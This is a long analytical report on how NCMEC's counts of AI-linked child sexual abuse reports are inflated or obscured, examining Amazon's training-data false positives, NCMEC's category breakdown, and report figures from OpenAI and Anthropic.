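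The invented numbers are close to the real ones. Amazon says it scanned "billions of pieces" of public content but does not publish the exact number. If it scanned 2 billion pieces, the tool wrongly matched about one harmless item in 1,800, and if it scanned 10 billion, about one in 9,000.

A loose threshold makes good sense for cleaning training data. In the example, it removes 500 more abuse images along with a million harmless pictures, which is a small loss from a collection of 2 billion. The same threshold is a very poor choice for reports to NCMEC, because each additional real find comes with 2,000 false reports. Amazon seems to have chosen its threshold for cleaning training data and used it for reporting as well.

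Amazon could have kept the loose threshold and had people check the matches before reporting them. At ten seconds per picture, checking all 1.1 million would have taken about 3,050 hours, or roughly a year and a half of one person's working time, which is not an enormous job for a company of Amazon's size.

Amazon's confirmed finds come closer to a prevalence estimate than its 1.1 million reports do, because they have a rough denominator, which reports to NCMEC almost always lack. If the company scanned at least 2 billion items, it confirmed at most about two per million as CSAM. This covers only known CSAM in one company's selection of web data, so the full share was probably higher.

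### The form, the clearinghouse and the company

Pfefferkorn blames both NCMEC and Amazon. NCMEC designs the form and had known for a year that the box was ambiguous. But in September 2025 it published an article about an "alarming increase" in AI-linked reports without explaining what such a report might contain. Amazon could have cleared up the confusion at any time with a few sentences about where its reports came from. It filed about two-thirds of the year's reports after the New York Times article, when it already knew how the public was interpreting them.

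NCMEC replied within a day or so, and Pfefferkorn added a summary of the reply to the letter. NCMEC was in the early stages of a multi-year rebuild of its reporting systems, partly to allow more detailed reports. But companies decide almost entirely for themselves what to enter, so a better form wouldn't guarantee more detail. NCMEC wrote of Amazon, "They choose not to give detail." NCMEC had learned about the false positives only the week before.

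This is a fair reply about Amazon's reports, since adding boxes doesn't help if a company leaves them empty, but it doesn't explain why NCMEC published a count of those reports without a warning. Amazon AI Services had gone from about 84 reports a day in 2024 to more than 2,000, with no files attached, and NCMEC had told the company clearly that the reports were useless to police. Even without knowing about the false positives, NCMEC could have told journalists that it did not know whether Amazon's reports involved AI-generated images. NCMEC also has ties to Amazon, which, according to Bloomberg, helps to fund it and holds a seat on its board.

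Amazon says its threshold was deliberately cautious because it wanted to be sure that no abuse image ended up in a model, and it would rather report too much than miss something. Training on such images could make a model better at producing them, and copying them harms the children again. These are strong reasons to remove doubtful files, but they don't justify reporting those files.

The company also said in its defence that it had no useful details to report. The spokesperson told Bloomberg that this was because of how Amazon had sourced the data. According to NCMEC, an Amazon representative had said that the systems were designed not to keep information about the content or the user. By April, however, Amazon had reviewed the matches by hand and given NCMEC whatever web addresses it had for the confirmed images. Amazon therefore either had at least some of the missing information or could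 recover it.

### Why companies report too much

The law penalises platforms for missed reports but not for needless ones. Grossman told reporters that "the system incentivises platforms to be very conservative" (The Star, *Report urges fixes to online child exploitation CyberTipline before AI makes it*, 2024).

Political pressure has also given companies a reason to keep their report counts high. In April 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google, Microsoft, Discord and X about the "puzzling and alarming decrease" in their reports (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Launches Inquiry with Tech Companies on Efforts to Protect Kids Online*, 2025). A company whose reports fell because it had eliminated a million false positives might have received the same letter.

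Fines alone can't explain what Amazon did, though. Google and OpenAI also scan their training data and report what they find, and they are subject to the same law. NCMEC told Bloomberg that companies other than Amazon had made only "a handful" of such reports, with more detail about where the material came from. Its later breakdown lists more than 12,000 reports by other companies of CSAM in training data, which is more than a handful but only about 1 percent of Amazon's number. Companies have an incentive to over-report, and filing many false positives does them little harm, but only Amazon took over-reporting this far.

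The law also probably did not require Amazon to file most of these reports, since the duty to report depends on actual knowledge. An unchecked match is poor evidence of abuse material when 250 out of 251 such matches are wrong, and Amazon knew that its threshold produced many errors. A court might disagree, and a cautious lawyer would probably still advise reporting.

### How the misreading reached the Senate

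Pfefferkorn found the misreading in a press release for a Senate bill about keeping CSAM out of AI models. The release cited the New York Times for the claim that AI-generated material had "proliferated at an alarming rate". Amazon's reports were still relevant to the bill because they came from an attempt to keep CSAM out of a model.

On 2 March 2026, a month after Bloomberg's investigation, Senator Grassley wrote to NCMEC that AI-related cases were "skyrocketing" and still gave the 440,419 reports as evidence. A footnote in his letter cites the Bloomberg article that explained where most of those reports had come from.

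The misreading's influence on laws is harder to establish. Techdirt asserts that politicians proposed legislation and allocated resources based on the numbers, but its only specific example is the press release. Congress had other reasons to act. Dozens of states had already passed laws against AI-generated CSAM, and legislators told the Stanford researchers that they were motivated by cases in which prosecutors could not bring charges or classmates had made fake nude pictures of girls.

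One pending bill could make the count even harder to interpret. The 2025 STOP CSAM Act, which had passed out of committee by August 2025, would require companies to indicate whether a reported file was created or altered with AI or any other software, if that information is reasonably available. Companies that knowingly left this out or knowingly gave false information would face a penalty of $50,000 to $250,000. The penalty for false information would at least give them a reason not to label files carelessly. But Pfefferkorn points out that the definition is broad enough to include a real photograph that someone has brightened or turned black and white. If companies used the "Generative AI" box to comply, they would have to tick it even for pictures made without generative AI.

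### The inquiry of 2026 and its results

Grassley's letter to NCMEC in March began an inquiry by the Senate Judiciary Committee. In April he wrote to eight companies that together had filed 81 percent of all reports in 2025. The committee accused them of failing to report sufficiently, but several of NCMEC's complaints were about reports that companies should not have filed. NCMEC said that TikTok, which filed 3.6 million reports, had routinely included content unrelated to child exploitation, and that Discord had sent adult pornography and gore.

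Other complaints concerned missing details. The share of reports from Grindr, a dating app, that contained any location fell from 35 percent in 2024 to 4 percent in 2025. None of Amazon AI Services' 1.1 million reports contained a location or a suspect. They make up about half of the provider reports that NCMEC could not link to any place, so they also made average report quality look worse than it was at other companies. Meta did not accept the criticism and said it was disappointed by NCMEC's description of its reporting.

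In their replies, which the committee released in June, the companies promised changes. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*, Discord would combine its reports into 12-hour batches to avoid duplicates, and Roblox, a gaming platform, would change its threshold to file fewer reports that police can't use. In an August letter, NCMEC wrote that all eight companies had significantly improved their reporting. That may be right, but the committee's summary of the letter, *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, contains no new figures on what share of reports police can use.

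Amazon's changes are more concrete. Its employees now check matches from the public web before the company reports them, and the reports include the files, their names and the web addresses where Amazon found them. With an address, NCMEC can ask the website's host to remove the image, even if nobody knows who uploaded it. The summary of NCMEC's August letter lists changes the companies made but no change to the "Generative AI" box.

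With these improvements, Amazon AI Services will file a few thousand reports instead of 1.1 million if it confirms as many images in 2026 as it did in 2025. The total number of AI-linked reports could then fall by more than half even if people misuse AI much more. A headline that presented this fall as a decline in AI-generated abuse would repeat the mistake of July 2025 in the opposite direction.

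## What the other 400,000 AI-linked reports of 2025 contain

On 16 November 2026 Childlight, a child safety research institute at the University of Edinburgh, published its yearly index, the *2026 Into the Light Index on Global Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2026). The first figure on its front page is an 8,411 percent "rise in reports of AI-generated CSAM globally". News sites reported it the same day, including IBTimes UK in *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026). The figure comes from NCMEC's count of AI-linked reports, which rose from 4,700 in 2023 to more than 400,000 in 2025, not counting the 1.1 million that Amazon filed about its training data.

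The 8,411 percent increase is much less exact than it looks, because it is calculated from two rounded totals, 4,700 and 400,000. If the 2025 total was really 410,000, the increase was 8,623 percent. The wording is a bigger problem, because most of these reports do not establish that any AI-generated CSAM exists.

Childlight was more careful in the index itself, warning that reporting practices can make the figures look like a surge in AI-generated CSAM, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). Tech Times UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Soar 8,400%* (2026) adds that the researchers thought changes in detection may have contributed too, and Radar Digital's *Child exploitation and AI* (2026) notes that the rise in reports can't by itself measure how much exploitation has grown. None of these cautions appears next to the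 percentage on the index's front page.

According to Childlight's index for 2025, AI-linked reports rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, an increase of 1,325 percent. Nobody had counted the material itself, but The Christian Institute, a British campaign group, presented the figure as growth in material in *AI child abuse content soars over 1,300 per cent across the globe*. In February 2026 Angelo Tapales, a Philippine child welfare official, also told a press conference that AI-generated "materials increased by 1,325 percent globally", according to Manila Bulletin's *Gov't airs concerns of AI's emerging threat in online sexual abuse* (2026). If the 67,000 included the 30,759 reports that Amazon AI Services filed in 2024, the number of other reports grew by only about 670 percent.

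### NCMEC's breakdown

NCMEC counts a report as AI-linked if it has a "nexus" to generative AI, which can mean almost any connection. In March 2026 it began to publish a breakdown of the 2025 reports. These are the figures in NCMEC's later version, without Amazon's reports:

| Category | Reports | Share | What the category leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ | 2% | Whether the user made it or got it from someone else |
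| Users attempting to generate it with an uploaded file and text prompts | 30,000+ | 8% | Whether the tool produced anything |
| Users using AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, without text prompts | 145,000+ | 37% | What the user wanted, and what the tool did |
| CSAM that companies found in training data | 12,000+ | 3% | Who put it online |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000+ | 1% | Whether any imagery was involved |
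| AI involved in an unknown way | 200,000+ | 50% | Almost everything |

Only the 7,000 reports in the top row are by definition about finished AI-generated CSAM. That figure is the number of reports, not of images or offenders, and it includes only cases in which somebody recognised the material as AI-generated.

The 30,000 attempts are good evidence of intent, because the company had both the file and the request. But a request that the tool refused still counts as an attempt, and a user who tries again after each refusal may generate several reports. A company with strict safeguards could therefore file many such reports while its tool produces no abuse material.

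The category of 145,000 reports is the largest that NCMEC could describe, and the hardest to interpret. NCMEC first described it as users "using AI tools to alter or manipulate CSAM files without prompts". Its later wording, "to engage or alter a CSAM file without text prompts included", is broader, since someone can engage with a file without changing it. The later wording also leaves unclear whether the user wrote no prompt or the company left the prompt out of the report. Tech Times UK took it to mean the second. If that is right, NCMEC often can't know whether the user asked the tool to alter the file, describe it or do something else.

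These reports may still be very useful to the police, because a person who uploads CSAM to an AI tool possesses CSAM, which is a serious offence whatever the tool does next. But the user already had the reported file, so the category is better evidence of existing material turning up on a new kind of service than of new material.

NCMEC's annual report nevertheless adds up the three largest categories of user behaviour and describes the sum, more than 182,000, as reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-generated CSAM. The 145,000 reports without prompts make up four-fifths of that sum. Some of these users were surely trying to generate new material, but the breakdown gives no reason to assume that all of them were.

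The 12,000 reports about training data, like Amazon's, concern files a company collected rather than anything a user did with AI. They belong in a count of CSAM on the web, and it is odd to treat them as misuse of AI. The 3,000 other reports may be about very serious harm, such as grooming, but may not involve images.

The table has no separate category for users who only typed a request and uploaded nothing, although Pfefferkorn lists such requests among the things companies report under the "Generative AI" box. Reports of these requests may be among the unexplained reports or elsewhere in the table.

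Based on these categories, the number of reports that involved finished AI-generated CSAM could be anywhere from 7,000 to about 385,000. The higher figure assumes that every attempt succeeded and every unexplained report concerned a finished image. Neither extreme is likely, and NCMEC has published nothing that would narrow the range much.

### The 70,000 reports missing from the first version

In the March 2026 version, NCMEC put the number of unexplained reports at 133,000 rather than 200,000. With that figure, the six categories add up to about 330,000. Subtracting Amazon's 1.1 million reports from the total of 1.5 million leaves 400,000, and rounding can't account for the difference of 70,000.

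NCMEC's page on generative AI gave the same numbers until at least May. By August NCMEC had replaced 133,000 with "more than 200,000" and left the other five figures unchanged, which brings the sum to about 397,000 and closes the gap. The simplest explanation is that NCMEC had left some 67,000 reports out of its first breakdown and later added them to the unexplained ones, but the page doesn't mention the revision.

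The revision also changed the headline total for 2025. The older page gave 1.5 million AI-linked reports and then set Amazon's apart. The newer one gives "more than 400,000" and does not mention Amazon, so a reader comparing the two might think NCMEC had corrected a large error. This helps explain a confusing passage in EconoTimes, which notes that Childlight discusses Amazon's 1.1 million reports separately and does not identify them as part of the 400,000. The 400,000 already excludes Amazon's reports, so subtracting them from it would remove them twice.

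Leaving Amazon out makes the 2025 total more informative, but the page still gives 67,000 for 2024, with no indication that NCMEC removed Amazon's reports from that year too. Comparing 2023 with 2025 avoids this problem, because Amazon's channel for training data can't have contributed to the 4,700 reports for 2023. Amazon set it up in 2024, according to a company statement in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

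### Growth under different definitions

The growth since 2023 depends almost entirely on which reports one counts. The only published figure for 2023 is the total of 4,700, so every row here has to start from it:

| Reports counted in 2025 | Number | Growth factor from 4,700 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI-linked reports | 1,500,000 | 319 | 31,800% |
| Without Amazon AI Services | 400,000 | 85 | 8,400% |
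| Possessing, generating or attempting, as NCMEC groups them | 182,000 | 39 | 3,800% |
| Generating or possessing, plus attempts with prompts | 37,000 | 7.9 | 690% |
| Generating or possessing only | 7,000 | 1.5 | 49% |

Reports in the last row's category grew by at least 49 percent from 2023 to 2025, and no maximum has been published. Saying that AI-generated CSAM grew by only 49 percent would be as wrong as the headline, because the 4,700 reports of 2023 included every kind of link to AI, while the 7,000 in the last row are a single category. If 700 of the 2023 reports fell into that category, it grew tenfold. If its share was the same in both years, a little under 2 percent, there were only about 80 such reports in 2023 and the category grew 85-fold, as fast as the total.

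A breakdown of the 2023 reports would solve part of this problem. In June 2026 Jon Ossoff, a US senator from Georgia who was investigating the subject, asked NCMEC for a similar breakdown. He asked it to define a "generative AI nexus" and to give separate yearly figures since 2023 for chatbot conversations, AI-generated CSAM and several other kinds of report (Ossoff 2026). His request suggests that the term still had no clear public definition, although the AI-linked totals had been in circulation for more than two years.

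NCMEC began tracking AI-linked reports in January 2023, but companies could not flag a file as AI-generated on the form until October. For the first nine months, NCMEC could identify a link to AI only in other ways, such as from a company's written note or an analyst's judgement. Some AI-linked reports must have gone into the general total unnoticed, and even a perfect breakdown of the 2025 reports would not correct the 2023 starting count.

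Missing the AI link in a small share of 2023 reports would have been enough to distort the growth rate. NCMEC received 36.2 million reports that year, so the 4,700 linked to AI were one in 7,700. If NCMEC and the companies overlooked a link to AI in just one more report out of every 7,700, the true starting figure was 9,400, and the growth factor was 43 instead of 85. An error of 4,700 in the 2025 total would change the growth factor by only about 1 percent.

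NCMEC's labelling can also raise the count. The AI-linked total includes reports in which NCMEC staff labelled an image or video as AI-generated, even if the company did not. Staff probably recognised more of this material as they gained practice, which would raise the total without any change in what users did. Estimates from survey data also depend on definitions. In an audit statement for the June update of Childlight's *Into the Light Index* by Stevenson, Krzeczkowska and colleagues (2026), the statistician Bernard Silverman called its estimates "conditional on the exact definitions used".

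### A sudden rise in late 2025

NCMEC describes the growth since 2023 as "a steady rise", but the half-year figures are anything but steady. NCMEC counted 6,835 AI-linked reports in the first half of 2024 and 440,419 in the first half of 2025. Subtracting these from the yearly totals gives the other two halves. The last column removes Amazon's reports, and its ranges reflect the uncertainty about how many of them NCMEC had counted:

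| Period | All AI-linked reports | Without Amazon AI Services |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 6,835 | At most 6,800 |
| July–December 2024 | About 60,000 | 29,000 to 60,000 |
| January–June 2025 | 440,419 | 60,000 to 105,000 |
| July–December 2025 | About 1,060,000 | 295,000 to 340,000 |

Roughly three-quarters or more of the 400,000 reports therefore arrived in the second half of 2025. People may have misused AI tools much more in those months, but reports could also have increased three to six times within half a year because a few companies began to scan uploads to their AI tools, or because NCMEC started to count reports it had previously left out. It isn't possible to tell from the totals which of these explanations is right.

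NCMEC's staff seem to have been slow to see the increase. In January 2026 Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that apart from Amazon's, the AI-related reports of 2025 had come in "really, really small volumes". Pfefferkorn quoted this with relief and concluded that reports of AI-generated CSAM were very low in volume. Two months later NCMEC published a total that included 400,000 reports that did not come from Amazon. McNulty may have meant that each of the other companies filed few reports compared with Amazon, or NCMEC may not have finished sorting the reports by then. Pfefferkorn's conclusion fits the 7,000 reports of finished material but is much harder to defend for the 182,000.

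### A narrower count from Georgia

The closest thing to a consistent series covers only Georgia. At an event with Senator Ossoff in July 2026, John Shehan, a senior vice president at NCMEC, said that NCMEC had passed the Georgia Bureau of Investigation 14 reports about AI-generated CSAM in 2023, 105 in 2024, 202 in 2025 and 448 in the first three months of 2026, according to *Sen. Ossoff Investigating the Risks to Children from AI*, from Ossoff's office.

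These reports rose 14-fold from 2023 to 2025, while all AI-linked reports rose 85-fold. In 2025 alone, they almost doubled, while all AI-linked reports, excluding Amazon's for that year, grew sixfold. This supports the suspicion that much of the national growth came from reports about something other than AI-generated images.

The numbers are too small to support much more than that. With 20 reports in 2023 instead of 14, the factor would have been 10. The category is also probably broader than the 7,000 reports in NCMEC's breakdown. Georgia has about 3 percent of the American population, so its 202 reports would be a plausible share of the 7,000 only if nearly all of the 7,000 concerned users in the United States. Only 9 percent of all CyberTipline reports in 2025 concerned users there.

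The first quarter of 2026 is the most worrying part of the series, with more reports than the previous three years combined. The senator's office calculates a 3,100 percent increase by comparing these three months with all of 2023. At an annual rate, the increase would be about four times as large. But a count from one quarter in one state is also especially sensitive to one company's new reporting practice or a single case with many reports.

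### AI-generated files that nobody marked

The errors described so far mostly make AI-generated CSAM look more common than the reports can prove, but companies' failure to label files makes it look less common. In the three years to December 2025, companies marked about 11,000 files as AI-generated, while NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000, or about 14 for every one that companies marked.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the companies, because they could mark files for only 27 of those 36 months. But at the same rate over all 36 months, their total would still have been less than 15,000, so the missing months explain very little of the difference.

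The 158,000 files are also hard to reconcile with the breakdown of reports. Companies attach about three files per report on average. At that rate, 158,000 files would come from more than 50,000 reports over three years, yet NCMEC put only 7,000 reports from 2025 in the category for generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM. Either the reports in that category contain unusually many files, or many AI-generated images are in reports that NCMEC placed in other categories.

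NCMEC's annual report does not explain how analysts decide that a file is AI-generated. NCMEC says that analysts label the type of content, the estimated age of the child and other details that help police to set priorities. To judge whether an image is AI-generated, they can presumably consider how it looks, which service reported it, what the company wrote about it and whether it resembles older material. NCMEC has published no error rate for these judgements.

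Analysts are especially likely to miss realistic files. Engadget's *Reports indicate a massive uptick in AI-generated CSAM throughout the internet* describes AI images and videos as increasingly realistic. An analyst has no reason to label an image as AI-generated if it looks like an ordinary photograph, especially if it came from a social network rather than an AI company. If analysts recognised 80 percent of AI-generated files in one year and 40 percent two years later, the number of labelled files would stay the same even if the actual number had doubled.

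Analysts never see some files because of the legal limits on opening files that nobody at the company viewed. In 2025 companies submitted 21.2 million distinct images and videos, and NCMEC labelled 14.6 million files. Many of the rest were probably copies of files labelled in earlier years, but NCMEC does not say how many remained unlabelled.

The 158,000 files that NCMEC labelled are therefore best read as a minimum for the AI-generated files in reports, provided that analysts rarely label real pictures as artificial. Companies submitted 55.7 million images and videos in 2025 alone, so the three-year total of 158,000 is less than 0.3 percent of one year's files. The true number would have to be about 2.8 million, nearly 18 times the labelled number, to reach even 5 percent of that year's files. NCMEC gives only a combined total for the three years, so the labelled files cannot be used to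 calculate a growth rate either.

According to EconoTimes, Childlight recommends separate categories for wholly synthetic images, altered images of identifiable children and material that mixes the two. This would make file counts much more informative, because only some of these images depict a child whom police could find. It would do little to clarify the 200,000 unexplained reports, because NCMEC doesn't know what part AI played in them.

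### The identified victims

NCMEC also counts children, and knows of more than 275 identified "direct victims" of AI-generated CSAM. It dates these identifications to 2024 and 2025 on its AI page, but to the period since 2023 in its annual report. Both can be correct if no victims were identified in 2023.

This is the smallest number in NCMEC's statistics on AI and in one respect the most solid, because each case represents a particular child rather than a file or a submission. In many of the cases, the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. That is a strong argument against treating AI-generated material as a victimless crime. It also means a report about an AI-generated image can lead police to someone who is a danger to a real child.

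However, 275 is a minimum for the number of children affected, and probably a very low one. Like NCMEC's general count of identified victims, it leaves out children nobody has identified, and a child whose picture a stranger altered may never learn of it. Wholly synthetic images don't add to the count because they show no particular child, even when the person who made them is also abusing a child.

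The 275 victims in two years average about 140 a year, equal to about 7 percent of the 1,986 identified children NCMEC added to its general database of CSAM victims in 2023. The corresponding share for the files is less than 0.3 percent. The comparison of victims is rough, because the two counts cover different years and may follow different rules. But the gap between the percentages is plausible if offenders in AI cases often know the child, since a school or family can then identify the victim without a platform's report.

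## Reports filed by OpenAI and Anthropic

NCMEC's totals for AI-linked reports combine reports from companies that look for different things in different ways, so it helps to follow individual companies over time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, both publish half-yearly counts. Both filed few reports at first, with 329 from OpenAI and one from Anthropic in 2023, according to NCMEC's *2023 CyberTipline Reports by Electronic Service Providers (ESP)* (2024).

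Even if NCMEC counted all 330 as AI-linked, they were only 7 percent of that year's 4,700. Most of the others probably came from social networks and other services where people share files. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI filed about 70 percent of the AI-linked reports that did not come from Amazon. Within two years, the AI-linked total had therefore shifted from mainly reflecting what turned up on ordinary platforms to mainly reflecting what AI companies noticed in their own products.

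### OpenAI's figures

The figures for 2024 come from a letter to two US senators by Chan Park, who ran OpenAI's policy work in the United States and Canada (Park 2024). OpenAI published the 2025 figures in a short report and the 2026 figures on its *Trust & transparency* page.

| First half of | Reports | Items of content | Items per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.43 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 0.99 |
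| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.00 |

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page shows only the latest half-year, so the number of reports it filed in the second halves of 2024 and 2025 can only be estimated. NCMEC counted about 60,000 AI-linked reports from all companies in the second half of 2024, so OpenAI filed at most that many if NCMEC counted all of OpenAI's reports as AI-linked. For the second half of 2025, a reasonable guess is between 75,000 and 127,000, OpenAI's figures for the half-years before and after. In that case, companies other than OpenAI and Amazon filed at least 168,000 AI-linked reports in those months, up from about 30,000 in the first half of the year by the New York Times figures, and most of the sudden rise in late 2025 would not have come from OpenAI.

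OpenAI says that "multiple reports may be submitted for the same user", and it counts an item again each time the item appears in another account. Its report total also includes supplemental reports, which add information about very serious cases such as ongoing abuse. The figures therefore don't measure the number of offenders or distinct images.

OpenAI's reports cover more than pictures its models have made. In *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company says it reports all instances of CSAM, "including uploads and requests". A reported item may therefore be a file the user already had or a request the model refused.

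NCMEC's breakdown for 2025 suggests that uploads or unexplained cases make up a substantial share of OpenAI's count. Four of the six categories (finished material, attempts with prompts, training data and other uses) contain about 52,000 reports from all companies for the whole year, while OpenAI alone filed 75,000 in six months. If NCMEC counted all of OpenAI's reports as AI-linked, at least 23,000 must be in the other two categories, which cover users who engaged with a CSAM file without a text prompt and cases where AI's role was unknown.

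### The 79-fold rise

In December 2025 WIRED drew attention to the rise in OpenAI's reports between the first halves of 2024 and 2025, in an article that Ars Technica also ran as *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). The number of reports grew 79-fold while the number of items grew 23-fold, because the average report covered more than three items in 2024 and just under one in 2025. At the 2024 ratio, OpenAI would have filed about 21,700 reports in the first half of 2025 instead of 75,000.

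WIRED also noted that ChatGPT had about four times as many weekly users as a year earlier. With that figure, the rise splits into three parts:

| Term | Growth factor | Natural logarithm | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 4.0 | 1.386 | 32% |
| Items per user | 5.7 | 1.746 | 40% |
| Reports per item | 3.5 | 1.240 | 28% |
| **Reports** | **79** | **4.372** | **100%** |

Reports per user grew by a factor of about 20, and items per user by a factor of about 6. The growth in items per user is the better guide to changes in users' behaviour, because the number of reports can rise when the same items are split into more reports.

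Even the smaller factor is rough, because the user figure covers ChatGPT, while OpenAI's reports may also concern people who use its models through other companies' apps. OpenAI may also have changed what it counts as an item. The ratio was almost exactly one item per report two years in a row, which looks like the result of a fixed rule. It was 3.4 before that, and OpenAI's definitions do not explain why.

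OpenAI told WIRED that its reports increased because more of its products accepted image uploads, it had expanded its capacity to review cases, and its products had become more popular. The fourfold growth in users explains only part of the increase, so the first two changes must explain the rest, unless misuse per user also rose.

Wider access to image uploads could account for much of the increase. Only users who can upload images can upload CSAM, so they are the relevant population. Suppose a quarter of users had the feature in early 2024 and all of them had it a year later. The number of possible uploaders would have grown 16-fold, and items per possible uploader by only about 40 percent. The increase in incidents on OpenAI's services would still be real, but it would not necessarily mean an increase in new material.

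OpenAI told Thorn that a person reviews every image and video its systems flag, including hash matches, according to *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), a progress report on the commitments of 11 AI companies. This should keep false positives far below Amazon's level, but it also means that OpenAI can't report more files than its reviewers have time to check. If they could not keep up in early 2024, hiring more reviewers would have raised the share of flagged files that the company reported, even if users behaved as before.

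OpenAI may also have begun checking more kinds of content. Park's December 2024 letter describes a system for finding CSAM that users try to upload to "our image tools". Nine months later, the company described using hash matching and a classifier on content uploaded to its products, and monitoring users' prompts. The two descriptions may differ only in wording, since the letter was short and mainly about another subject. But if OpenAI started reporting text requests between the two half-years, it added a new category of incidents to the count.

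Changes in detection and reporting could explain the entire factor of 5.7 only if OpenAI reported no more than about 17 percent of incidents in early 2024. That is quite possible for a company with a new product, few reviewers and little monitoring of prompts. If OpenAI was already reporting 40 percent, better detection and reporting could have increased reports by at most 2.5 times, and incidents per user must have more than doubled. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the 2024 share, so outsiders cannot determine whether misuse per user rose.

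With four times as many users, the total number of incidents would have stayed level only if misuse per user had fallen by 75 percent. OpenAI's account contains no evidence of such a fall, so total misuse very likely grew.

### From 2025 to 2026

From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, OpenAI's reports and items both rose by 69 percent. The number of items per report hardly changed, so this increase is easier to interpret than the previous one. The number of reports per user would not have changed if the number of users also grew by 69 percent, but OpenAI does not publish a user figure alongside its child safety figures. Its range of products also changed. Ars Technica points out that the Sora video app came out in September 2025, so only the later figures could include reports from it.

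A change in reporting could soon lower the count. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI*, a policy paper from April 2026, recommends that providers bundle reports by user or incident instead of filing one for each file. The company's own figures for January to June still show one item per report, so either it had not yet followed this advice or few of its cases involve several files. If it went back to 3.4 items per report, the 126,226 items of early 2026 would produce about 36,800 reports, a 71 percent drop without any change in what users did.

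### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's numbers are much smaller, but they have also risen steeply:

| Period | Number | Unit | Per month | Methods Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2024 – 31 March 2025 | 859 | Images | 75 | Hash matching |
| January–June 2025 | 613 | Items | 102 | Hash matching |
| July–December 2025 | 5,005 | Items | 834 | Hash matching and classifiers |
| January–June 2026 | 15,079 | Reports | 2,513 | Hash matching and classifiers |

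The first two periods overlap by three months. The unit changed from items to reports in 2026, but this probably did not cause a large break in the series, because Anthropic told Thorn that it had filed 859 reports about the 859 images in the first row.

The eightfold jump in late 2025 coincided with a change in how Anthropic described its methods. In May, Anthropic's *Progress on our Child Safety Commitments* (2025) said the company was still introducing tools to detect new CSAM. On 7 August, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only hash matching of known material. By 29 January 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed "hash-matching technology and detection classifiers". The jump probably occurred because the company began using a classifier in the second half of 2025 and found images it had previously missed.

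A July 2026 breakdown makes this explanation much less convincing. Of the 15,079 reports in the first half of the year, Anthropic (2026) attributes 12,614 (84 percent) to hash matching and 2,018 (13 percent) to the classifier for new CSAM. Another 193 concern grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent danger to a child. Anthropic does not explain the remaining 254.

Most of the growth must have come from something other than the classifier, such as more users, longer hash lists, scanning in more parts of the service, or more people uploading CSAM. The classifier would have had to find 88 percent of the items in late 2025 to cause that period's whole jump, but a few months later it produced only 13 percent of reports. Hash matching alone produced about 21 times as many reports in early 2026 as items a year earlier. The classifier may have contributed indirectly, because once someone confirms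 a new picture and adds it to a hash list, later copies count as hash matches.

Anthropic does not publish the user numbers that would help separate these causes. It does publish the number of accounts it bans for any violation of its rules, which rose from 690,000 in the first half of 2025 to 1.45 million in the second and 11.4 million in early 2026. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3 percent in the first of these periods to 11 percent in the last. Most of these bans presumably have nothing to do with child safety, but the figures show that the company's enforcement was changing rapidly, and perhaps becoming less accurate, while its child safety reports tripled.

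Anthropic's figures also show that an AI-linked report may have little to do with AI-generated images. Claude could not produce images in May 2025, so it cannot have made any of the 613 items in the first half of that year. They were copies of known files that users had uploaded. Anthropic scans only the services it runs itself. If someone uses Claude through another company's platform, that company is responsible for detection, and any report would appear in that company's count.

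### Why report counts are a poor way to rank AI companies

OpenAI filed about eight times as many reports as Anthropic in the first half of 2026. A parent or regulator can learn very little from this about which company's products are safer, because the companies have different numbers of users, offer different features and report different things. Pfefferkorn made a similar point about Amazon, whose reports from training data gave the impression that its AI products were especially prone to generating CSAM. People looking for a safe tool could wrongly avoid a company whose report count is high because it searches thoroughly.

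The figures that companies gave Thorn show how far their practices differ. Thorn did not audit any of them. Civitai, a site that hosts other people's image models, and Invoke, which sells an image-generation service, counted from the time they joined Thorn's programme:

| Company | Abusive prompts detected | Related reports to NCMEC | What the company reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai | 338,292 | 191 | Generated images that a reviewer confirmed as CSAM |
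| Invoke | 3,302 | 3,302 | Users' prompts |
| Google (2024) | Not given | More than 600 | Known files that users uploaded with a prompt |
| Anthropic (April 2024 – March 2025) | Not given | 859 | Known files that users uploaded |

Invoke filed 17 times as many reports as Civitai, but Civitai had 102 times as many abusive prompts, so which service appears to have the larger problem depends on the measure used. If Civitai had filed a report for every abusive prompt, as Invoke did, it would have filed 338,292 reports, more than four times OpenAI's figure for the first half of 2025. If Invoke had reported only generated images, it would have filed no reports, because it had no system for detecting CSAM in them.

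Civitai's 191 reports don't measure how much material its safeguards missed. The company put the accuracy of its output detection at 75 to 80 percent, so it may well have missed some images. Invoke told Thorn it had not found a case in which its prompt filter missed an abusive request, but it would have trouble finding one because it doesn't check its output.

Report counts include refused requests, so the safer product can look worse. Suppose two image generators each receive 1,000 abusive requests. The first detects 900, refuses them and reports them all, so it produces at most 100 images. The second detects and reports only 50, so it may produce up to 950 images. A ranking by number of reports would make the first look 18 times as bad as the second.

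Attempts are still worth reporting, because a person who repeatedly asks for CSAM may be a danger to children whether or not the software complies, and police can investigate only if they are told. In its policy paper, OpenAI also asks American states to make clear that such attempts are crimes even when safeguards block the result. For measurement, though, attempts and finished images need separate totals, because finished images, unlike attempts, are evidence about the product as well as the user.

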